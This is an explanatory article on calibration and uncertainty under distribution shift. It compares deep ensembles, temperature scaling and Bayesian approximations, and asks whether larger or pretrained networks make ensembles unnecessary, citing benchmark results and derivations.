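# Do large pretrained models make deep ensembles and Bayesian uncertainty methods unnecessary under distribution shift?

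## What do calibration, distribution shift and an ensemble mean here?

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several neural networks that share one design but are trained separately from different random starting points. Around 2019 it became the usual recommendation for anyone who needed a network's confidence to stay trustworthy on data unlike the training data. Researchers now dispute whether it is still worth the extra computation, and the dispute mixes two claims. The first is that a single larger network does whatever an ensemble of smaller ones does. The second is that a pretrained model is already reliable enough that averaging several adds little. A pretrained model is a network trained on a large general dataset before it is adapted to a task, usually by fine-tuning, which means further training on the task's data.

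The claims about model size and pretraining need separate evidence, since a larger network need not be pretrained. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use image classifiers to argue that a larger single network can replace an ensemble. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight image tasks and found that the fine-tuned models had more trustworthy confidence under shift than those trained from scratch. They checked model size separately and attributed the improvement to pretraining rather than size. Ensembling still helped, though, and ensembles of fine-tuned models did best overall, which counts against the strong claim that pretraining makes ensembles unnecessary.

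### Distribution shift

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of uncertainty methods under shift, separates two cases.

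In covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same. For example, a classifier trained on sharp photographs of cats and trucks is tested on blurred ones. Each image still has a correct label, so we can count the errors and compare them with the classifier's confidence. We can't score answers this way when the images belong to new classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, has no correct answer available for a photograph of a house number. We can only ask that its probabilities spread out over the ten classes instead of concentrating on one.

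Real-world shifts tend to be more complicated than either case. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanner, the patient population and the share of patients with disease all change together.

### Scoring a probability

For each input a classifier outputs one probability per class. The largest is its confidence, and calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the prediction is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

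$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts the $n$ test predictions into $B$ bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. For example, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports results for an ordinary 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images with the most severe grade of artificial corruption. The network got 55.8% of the images right and had an ECE of 0.323, so its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average.

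ECE has some technical faults. The result depends on how one draws the bins, and it takes account only of the top class. A worse fault is that a useless predictor can get a perfect ECE, which is why most studies also report log loss or the Brier score. For one input whose true class is $y$, with $p_k$ the probability of class $k$ out of $K$,

$$\text{log loss} = -\log p_y, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)^2,$$

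where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Both scores are averages over the test set, and lower is better. (Some papers divide the Brier score by $K$, so figures from different papers can differ by that factor.) Both are proper scoring rules: in expectation, only the true probabilities achieve the best score.

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. The loss is 6.9 when a network gives the true class a probability of 0.001, compared with 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The Brier score as written here never exceeds 2, but Ovadia and colleagues consider its insensitivity to the probabilities of rare events a drawback.

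A useless predictor can have a low ECE. Suppose a task has two equally common classes. One predictor outputs 0.5 for each class on every input. It is right half the time, so its ECE is zero. Another always has a confidence of 0.8 and is right 90% of the time in each class. Its ECE is 0.10, so it looks worse by that measure. But it does better on the proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.20 against 0.50 and a log loss of 0.36 against 0.69.

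A standard decomposition of the Brier score, uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability, explains the difference. Uncertainty depends only on how common the classes are (0.50 here). Resolution measures how well the predictions separate inputs with different outcomes, and reliability is the calibration error. The constant predictor has zero calibration error and zero resolution. The useful predictor's calibration error raises its Brier score by 0.02, while its resolution lowers the score by 0.32. ECE measures calibration error but not resolution.

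Which method wins a comparison depends on the score used. In a test on tabular regression data under shift, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that on one dataset a deep ensemble had the best log loss, while a single network had the best calibration metrics. For the unshifted version, the paper attributes the ensemble's higher measured calibration error to the epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty that more knowledge could remove) that it adds to what a single network expresses.

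### Temperature scaling

Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, further training can still lower the log loss by raising the network's confidence. They also found that ECE increased with the depth and width of networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. The evidence in 2017 therefore suggested that making a network larger would not make it more reliable.

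Their remedy changes a single number. A network computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

With the weights frozen, one picks the temperature $T$ that minimises log loss on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting this one parameter reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100.

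But Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on clean images contains no information about a later shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of pretrained models for geospatial images, fitted $T$ on clean data and then tested on images with added cloud. For one model, ECE was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

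### The deep ensemble recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a less computationally demanding alternative to Bayesian neural networks. For classification, the method works as follows.

1. Choose one architecture that outputs class probabilities, and a proper scoring rule such as log loss as the training objective.
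2. Make $M$ copies and give each its own random initial weights. Each copy is a member of the ensemble, and the recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train every member on the whole training set, shuffling the data separately for each. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each example, nudge the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and train on the nudged copy as well.
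5. At test time, run the input through all members and average their probabilities, with equal weights: $\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$.

The members differ only in their random initialisation and the shuffling of their training data. Older ensemble methods trained each member on a different random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Networks trained on identical data still learn different functions, because the training loss has many separate low regions and the starting point affects which one a network reaches.

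The first few members of an ensemble provide most of the benefit. On in-distribution data from ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, a single network had an error of 22.2% and a log loss of 0.959. Five members reduced these to 19.1% and 0.809, and ten members to 18.7% and 0.789. An ensemble of $M$ members needs $M$ times the training, the memory and the computation per prediction, which is tolerable for a small image classifier but a serious obstacle for a model with billions of weights.

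### Averaging over a posterior

The recipe needs no theory beyond the observation that separately trained networks make different errors. Bayesian methods go the other way, from a theory to approximations of it. They start with a prior $p(w)$, which expresses beliefs about the network's weights $w$ before any data. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ turn the prior into a posterior, $p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)$. The prediction then averages over every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to its posterior probability:

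$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw$$

This is the Bayesian model average. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty in the formula. The term $p(y \mid x, w)$ represents aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the outcome itself, and the posterior $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ represents epistemic uncertainty.

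Ordinary training also has a Bayesian interpretation. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the usual penalty on large weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, so a trained network sits at a peak of the posterior. Predicting with that network alone treats the whole posterior as if it lay at that one point. The less the data constrain the weights, the more uncertainty this ignores, and for most networks the data constrain them poorly.

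Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network. In practice, researchers sample a few weight settings from an approximate posterior and average their predictions. Three methods for approximating the posterior are common in the literature. Variational inference approximates it with a distribution $q(w)$ from a simple family, often Gaussians, and adjusts $q$ to minimise its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch between distributions) from the posterior.

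The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian on the network's weights after training. Its covariance is the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, so the spread is wide in directions where the loss is flat. The method works on a network that someone else trained. Users often apply it only to the last layer, because the full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights.

Dropout randomly switches off units in a network during training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) introduced Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at test time, passes the input through the network several times and averages the outputs to get a prediction. Gal and Ghahramani also showed that training with dropout is a form of variational inference.

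Researchers disagree about whether a deep ensemble belongs on this list. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. They pointed out that a Bayesian average assumes one setting of the weights is correct and accounts for uncertainty about which one, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do well even if none is correct. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, disagreed, arguing that the members of a deep ensemble share one architecture, so the ensemble narrows to a single hypothesis as data accumulate, exactly as the posterior does.

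Their more practical argument is that variational inference and similar methods usually explore a single low region of the loss, where the sampled networks compute nearly the same function and add little to the average. Separately trained members land in different regions. On a small regression problem where heavy sampling gave a near-exact Bayesian answer, an ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than variational inference did. This result comes from one toy problem and supports a claim only about predictions. An ensemble is still a crude approximation of the posterior itself. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) treats it as a posterior made of $M$ equally weighted points, one at each trained solution.

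### Disagreement between members

An ensemble yields something that a single network's output does not, namely the amount by which its members differ on one input. Two measures of this disagreement are common. The variance takes the spread of the members' probabilities for each class and adds it up over classes:

$$\text{Var} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$$

Mutual information uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy:

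$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Some papers call the same quantity the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Abe and colleagues use a matching decomposition for variance. If the quadratic uncertainty of a prediction is $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, then the uncertainty of the averaged prediction equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance.

Take two members and two classes. One member gives class A a probability of 0.9, and the other gives it 0.5.

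| | Class A | Class B | Quadratic uncertainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Average of the members' uncertainties | | | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement (the difference) | | | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The averaged prediction is 0.7 for class A, with a quadratic uncertainty of 0.42. Of this, 0.34 is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions and 0.08 is the variance between them. The usual Bayesian interpretation treats the 0.34 as aleatoric and the 0.08 as epistemic. This interpretation is only as reliable as the members, because a mistake they all share produces no variance.

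The variance also has a meaning that requires no Bayesian assumptions, since it equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. The ensemble's score is 0.08 lower than its members' average whichever class is true, at 0.18 against 0.26 if it is A and 0.98 against 1.06 if it is B. Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging helps, but interpreting it as a measure of ignorance is a further step.

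Now suppose that both members had given class A a probability of 0.7. The averaged prediction and its uncertainty of 0.42 would be the same as before, but the variance would be zero. The ECE, log loss and Brier score of the averaged prediction would be the same for both ensembles and for one larger network that outputs 0.7. Joint predictions, which cover the labels of several inputs taken together, can distinguish the two ensembles.

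## Why did deep ensembles become the standard under distribution shift?

When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2016, Bayesian methods had the stronger theoretical basis, and it wasn't clear which approach would work better on shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues compared the two in 2019, in what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale test of this kind. Ensembles did best on most measures, and much of the later case for using them is based on this benchmark.

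### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues compared seven methods. The baseline was a single network with unadjusted probabilities, and the second method added temperature scaling to it. The next four were Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference, each applied either to the whole network or, to save compute, to the last layer only. The seventh was a deep ensemble of ten networks.

They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, both from scratch. They then tested the networks on corrupted copies of the test images. They used 16 types of corruption, such as blur and noise, at 5 intensities each, which made 80 shifted test sets per dataset. For MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, they rotated the images or slid them sideways.

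The text task used a small recurrent network that sorted newsgroup posts into ten topics. At test time it also received posts on ten other topics and sentences from an unrelated collection, to test whether it became less confident on them. The advertising task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome using 37 million records from the company Criteo. The shift came from replacing categorical features with random values at a chosen rate.

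### What happened as the shift grew

Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger shift for every method, and good calibration on clean data usually did not carry over to shifted data. The table gives ECE over the 80 corrupted versions of each image dataset. The versions with an ECE above the 75th percentile were mostly the stronger corruptions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
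|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On a typical CIFAR-10 corruption, dropout was marginally better calibrated than the ensemble, and temperature scaling was nearly as good. The ensemble did best on the harder corruptions, where its ECE was 0.110 and every other method's was at least 0.17. Temperature scaling still improved on the uncorrected network there, but much less than the ensemble did. On the advertising data, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113.

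The ensemble's advantage is clearer in the Brier score, because that score also reflects accuracy. The ensemble's median on CIFAR-10 was 0.299, against 0.349 for dropout and 0.425 for the single network. On ImageNet the ensemble scored 0.667 and the single network 0.733. Dropout's ECE there was less than half the single network's, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.754, because its probabilities were less informative.

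Ensembles also did best on text, where they were the only method whose predictions consistently became more uncertain on the unfamiliar topics. They came first again in a test on bacterial DNA, but were still badly overconfident. The networks learned to recognise ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar ones. Fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with confidence of 0.9 or more were right.

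Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 members and found that five gave most of the gain, so ten were more than the method needed. On the image tasks, the ensemble beat dropout and variational inference even though it averaged only ten predictions per input and they averaged 128 sampled predictions. The ensemble needed more storage than dropout, because it keeps a set of weights for each member and dropout keeps only one.

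### Where ensembles did not win

Variational inference had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on clean MNIST digits, but by far the best Brier score under strong rotation or sliding. It was less confident in general and much less often confidently wrong.

Variational inference did less well on larger problems. To make it work on CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to restrict it to one layer in each block of the network, remove a standard normalisation step and tune the initialisation carefully. They found it hard to get working at all on ImageNet or with recurrent networks. On the advertising data, its median Brier score was 0.512, slightly worse than predicting 50–50 every time. The last-layer version was easier to run but did not improve calibration on the corrupted images. Its median ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.135, against 0.127 for the plain network.

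The advertising data were another exception. Ensembles had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout overtook them once random values had replaced more than 60% of the categorical features. The ensemble's median ECE on these data was also no better than a single network's (0.100 against 0.097). The 2019 evidence for ensembles is therefore strong on corrupted photographs but more mixed on other data.

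### The test of network size

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one member, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by training networks with twice as many filters per layer, with and without dropout. At medium to high shift, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals, so the researchers concluded that capacity alone did not explain the ensemble's good calibration.

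This was a reasonable check for its time. Doubling the filters in a convolutional network roughly quadruples its weights, because the number of weights in each layer grows with the product of its input and output filters. The wider network was therefore about as large as an ensemble of four, and an ensemble of five had most of the benefit. If a fourfold increase in size were enough to produce that benefit, the wider network should have shown some of it.

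But the check was narrow. The published results cover only CIFAR-10, one small architecture and one increase in width. They don't show what happens with a network ten times as large, a deeper one or a more modern design. Ovadia and colleagues also didn't report results for a wide network with temperature scaling, an obvious alternative to an ensemble that takes little compute. They trained every image network from scratch, so the result has no bearing on pretraining. It rules out the simplest version of the claim that size explains everything, but not the broader claim Abe and colleagues made in 2022, that a suitable larger network can replace an ensemble.

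### Why separate seeds help

The benchmark showed that ensembles did better but not why. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) proposed an explanation based on the loss landscape, which is the training loss as a function of the network's weights. Networks trained from different random seeds reach different low-loss regions, whereas most practical Bayesian approximations sample around a single solution.

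To test this, they took trained networks and sampled new weights around each solution using dropout, two kinds of Gaussian and random directions. Even when the sampled weights were far from the original ones, the predictions stayed close to the original network's. Networks trained from different seeds had nearly orthogonal weight vectors and clearly different predictions. Random initialisation contributed more to this difference than shuffling the data did.

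Different predictions are useful only if they are also accurate, since anyone can create disagreement by damaging a network. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each sampled network's accuracy $a$ against its diversity, the share of $N$ test inputs on which its label differs from that of a reference network $f_0$, divided by its error rate:

$$\text{diversity}(f) = \frac{1}{1-a} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[f(x_n) \neq f_0(x_n)\bigr]$$

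The paper's two idealised limits help in reading the plot. Both assume ten classes and a reference network that is right 90% of the time. In the first, we change the network's predictions at random until its accuracy falls to 80%, and the altered copy disagrees with the original on about 11% of inputs. In the second, two networks that are each right 90% of the time make independent errors, and they disagree on about 19% of inputs with no loss of accuracy. Networks trained from separate seeds did not reach independence, but they combined accuracy and diversity better than any of the four sampling methods. The gap was wider on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

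Disagreement between networks matters most under shift. Suppose several networks are given a badly blurred image and each is confident, but in different classes. Averaging their predictions spreads the probability over those classes, so the ensemble's confidence is low. On a clean image the networks agree, and the average stays confident. Networks sampled around one solution tend to make the same confident mistake, so averaging them changes little. Fort and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions. It was 0.384 for networks trained from separate seeds and between 0.034 and 0.155 for samples from a single training run. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the difference between the methods grew with the intensity of the corruption.

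Later work has qualified this account. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) built ensembles whose members all lie in one low-loss region. They partly trained a network, made five copies, and finished training each with a different data order. On CIFAR-100 this ensemble reached 75.9% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for a normal deep ensemble and 73.4% for an average single member, so it lost about half of the gain from ensembling. They closed much of that gap by training the members to imitate the networks of a real deep ensemble while keeping them in one region. A single region can apparently hold diverse solutions, though ordinary training doesn't find them. These comparisons mainly concern accuracy on clean data, so they don't establish how much of the benefit under shift a single-region ensemble would keep.

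The other qualification concerns the Bayesian explanation of ensembles, which is that they do well because they approximate the posterior better. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of several methods on CIFAR-10 with those of a very compute-intensive sampler that should come close to the exact posterior. On corrupted images, dropout and one of the Gaussian methods matched the sampler more closely than a deep ensemble did. Other researchers have questioned whether the sampler covers the posterior, and Bayesian averaging has known problems under some covariate shifts. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the ensemble's success to a close approximation of the posterior, and diversity among accurate networks is the better-supported explanation.

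### Does the ranking still hold for small networks?

The advantage of deep ensembles mostly holds up, at least for networks trained from scratch and judged by the overall quality of their probabilities. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* repeated part of the 2019 protocol. On the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, the expected calibration error was 0.323 for a single network, 0.251 for dropout and 0.206 for a deep ensemble. The ensemble also had the lowest log loss (1.68, against 2.05 for dropout), although dropout was slightly more accurate.

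Artificial corruptions are a narrow kind of shift, so tests on naturally shifted data are stronger evidence. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested nine approximate Bayesian methods, including ensembles, with two small networks trained to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice. The shifted data came from narcoleptic mice, animals from other laboratories and rats. An ensemble of ten had the best average log loss and Brier score under shift for both networks. For one network, it reduced the Brier score under shift from 0.242 to 0.162, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.239. On unshifted data, the ensemble reduced the score by much less, from 0.094 to 0.070.

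With the other network, the ensemble was only slightly ahead, scoring 0.187 against 0.188 for a variational method that samples around one solution. The variational method was inconsistent, though, and did worse than the plain single network on the first architecture. Sørensen and colleagues also tested MultiSWAG, an ensemble that fits a Gaussian around each member and averages over that as well. It had a better average rank than the plain ensemble across the shifted datasets. Four of the five datasets contain only four to eight recordings each, too few to separate methods this close together.

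Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, studied hybrids that add a Bayesian approximation around each ensemble member, using images, text and molecules. The approximation helped small ensembles. With ten or more members, the plain ensemble generally did better on in-distribution data, and the hybrids were only very slightly better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

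The case for ensembles is less clear on calibration alone. An averaged prediction is never more confident than the members are on average, so ensembling can only lower a classifier's confidence or leave it unchanged. That helps when the members are overconfident, as they usually are under shift. On real-world shifts such as photographs from new wildlife cameras, Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembles of convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated by a wide margin, but tended to become underconfident where the members were already well calibrated. They found no benefit from ensembles when fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

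*VIKING* (2025) introduces a variational method of the same name and reports that an ensemble of five had the best predictive performance, while the new method was better calibrated with similar compute. The method's developers ran this comparison and tuned their method more directly than the ensemble. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still lists variational inference as weaker than ensembles under shift.

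The advantage of ensembles also depends on the strength of the shift. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured the rank correlation between each method's variance and the size of its errors. Under strong shift, it was 0.83 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.45 for dropout. Under mild shift, it was 0.04 for the ensemble and 0.42 for dropout, probably because the five networks had learned nearly the same function and so made similar predictions even where they were wrong.

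## Can one larger network do what a deep ensemble does?

Most studies that favour ensembles compare them with a network the size of a single member. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a wider network, but this only partly settled whether size explains the difference. In 2022, Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single larger network that is about equally accurate. They agreed that an ensemble does better than its own members, both on ordinary data and under shift, but they found no benefit that a suitable larger network couldn't also provide.

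### The networks and the shifted data

Abe and colleagues collected 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers, covering 32 architectures with two to five random seeds each, and 78 ImageNet classifiers, each with a different architecture. To build ensembles, they added ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five networks per architecture that differed only in initial weights and training data order.

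Abe and colleagues used three kinds of shifted data. The first is new test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating the original procedures. Networks still do worse on these than on the original test sets. The second is CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses shrunken ImageNet photographs. The third is artificially corrupted images, as in the 2019 benchmark. Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the first two kinds, which they call natural shifts.

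### Does disagreement respond to the shift itself?

The usual explanation for why ensembles work is that their members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues confirmed that the variance between members' predictions is higher on average out of distribution. But each member is also less certain on shifted data, and uncertain members tend to disagree more whether or not the input is shifted. The higher average variance could therefore just mean that the shifted test set contains more difficult images.

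An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the members' average uncertainty is 0.05 on easy images and 0.50 on hard ones, and their variance is 0.01 on easy images and 0.10 on hard ones. If 10% of the ordinary images and 40% of the shifted images are hard, the average variance rises from 0.019 on the ordinary images to 0.046 on the shifted ones. It more than doubles, although the members disagree no more on a hard shifted image than on a hard ordinary one.

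To separate the two explanations, Abe and colleagues compared the variance on ordinary and shifted images at the same level of average member uncertainty:

1. Run each image through the five members and record two numbers, the members' average quadratic uncertainty $u$ and the variance between their predictions.
2. For the ordinary images, fit a smooth curve $v_{\text{in}}(u)$ that gives the expected variance at each level of $u$.
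3. Fit a second curve, $v_{\text{out}}(u)$, for the shifted images.
4. Measure the gap between the curves as a fraction of the in-distribution one:

$$d = \frac{\sum_u \bigl[v_{\text{out}}(u) - v_{\text{in}}(u)\bigr]}{\sum_u v_{\text{in}}(u)}$$

5. Shuffle the images between the two sets 100 times and recompute $d$ each time, to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

If the shift itself increased disagreement, the second curve would lie clearly above the first. In the two main examples, the gap was only about 1%. The first example used an ensemble of five large residual networks, tested on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. The second used five copies of AlexNet, an older network, tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Other architectures gave similar results on the natural shifts, and so did measuring disagreement with mutual information instead of variance.

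The results on artificially corrupted images were less consistent. For some combinations of network and corruption, such as a 169-layer network on images with the strongest random noise, the variance was considerably higher than on ordinary images at the same member uncertainty. Abe and colleagues discounted these cases because they didn't follow a pattern across networks or corruptions. But ensembles had looked best under strong artificial corruptions in 2019, so the conditioning test is least conclusive in the setting that matters most to the case for ensembles.

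On natural shifts, though, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ensemble members are each confident but predict different classes. If this happened much more often on shifted data, members would disagree more there even on images where each one was confident. Most of the increase in disagreement seems to come from images on which each member is already unsure, and a single network's output also shows that uncertainty.

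Averaging still helps under shift, because the variance rises and the ensemble lowers its confidence more than it does on ordinary data. But it makes about the same correction to a shifted image as to an ordinary one on which the members' predictions are equally uncertain. Since networks are right less often at a given confidence under shift, the same correction will leave some of the overconfidence in place. This fits the 2019 finding that the calibration of ensembles also got worse as the shift grew.

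### What the result means for the Bayesian interpretation

Abe and colleagues ran a similar test on a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions whose posterior has an exact formula. They fitted it to 25 points with inputs between 0 and 5, then used it to make predictions for inputs between −5 and 5. The posterior variance was much higher below 0, where there were no training points, even when the noise in the outcomes was the same. Exact Bayesian inference therefore showed the difference that the ensembles had not.

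They concluded that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from a posterior, and they advised caution about using disagreement between members to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They took no position on whether averaging the members usefully approximates Bayesian averaging. Their Gaussian process example was one-dimensional, and how much its variance grows away from the data depends on the prior.

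A later position paper, *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025), argues instead that ensembles perform exact posterior averaging, under a prior learned from the data rather than fixed beforehand. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a posterior can be exact under a prior learned from the training data and still have too little variance on inputs far from those data. The argument changes how one classifies ensembles, but it doesn't make disagreement among their members a better warning of shift.

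### Disagreement as the gain from averaging

As mentioned earlier, the variance equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score. The proof is short. Let $t_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Member $m$'s error on class $k$ splits into its distance from the ensemble's average and the average's distance from the truth:

$$p_{m,k} - t_k = (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k) + (\bar{p}_k - t_k)$$

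Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' deviations from their own average sum to zero:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - t_k)^2 = (\bar{p}_k - t_k)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (p_{m,k} - \bar{p}_k)^2$$

Summing over the classes turns the left side into the members' average Brier score and the first term on the right into the ensemble's Brier score. The last term becomes the variance, so

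$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{Brier}(p_m)}_{\text{average member}} - \underbrace{\text{Brier}(\bar{p})}_{\text{ensemble}} = \text{Var}.$$

(The main text of Abe and colleagues' paper prints the left side with the opposite sign, which would make the variance negative. The derivation in their appendix ends with the correct sign.)

In the earlier two-member example, with A as the true class, the members score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. The ensemble scores 0.18, which is better than that average by exactly the variance, 0.08. The identity guarantees an improvement only over the average, and here the ensemble scores worse than the better member.

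### Do a larger network and an ensemble improve on the same images?

The variance among the members' predictions measures how much averaging helps on each image. Abe and colleagues then asked whether a larger network would improve on the same images. If the gains from averaging and from a larger network were unrelated, disagreement among the members might still capture something that only an ensemble can provide.

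"Deep Ensembles Work, But Is It Necessary?" compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer image networks, with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, the paper also calculated how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The paper concluded that disagreement among an ensemble's members estimates how much a larger network would improve a prediction.

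Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older 11-layer design, using CINIC-10 as the shifted data. The conference version of their paper gives much lower correlations for this pair.

| Ensemble compared with WideResNet-18-4 | Test data | Ensemble accuracy | Larger network's accuracy | Correlation of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% | 0.81 |
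| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% | 0.76 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 93.44% | 94.32% | 0.62 |
| VGG-11 | CINIC-10 | 67.88% | 68.84% | 0.61 |

A correlation of 0.61 means that one gain accounts for only about 37% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation comes from measuring both gains against the same small network. If that network happens to get an image badly wrong, almost any better model will show a large gain on it.

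Abe and colleagues did control for this. They compared how closely the gains match between two ensembles, or between two single networks, when measured from the same starting point. They found no statistically significant difference between these patterns and the one for an ensemble and a larger network. I find this more persuasive than the correlations, although failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing there is none.

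The comparison also matched the wide network and the ensemble on performance rather than size. If every layer of the wide network is four times as wide as in ResNet-18, it has about sixteen times as many weights as one member, or four times as many as the whole ensemble. The experiment therefore shows that a larger network can reproduce the ensemble's gains, but not that it can do so with the same number of weights.

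### Are ensembles more robust than their ordinary performance predicts?

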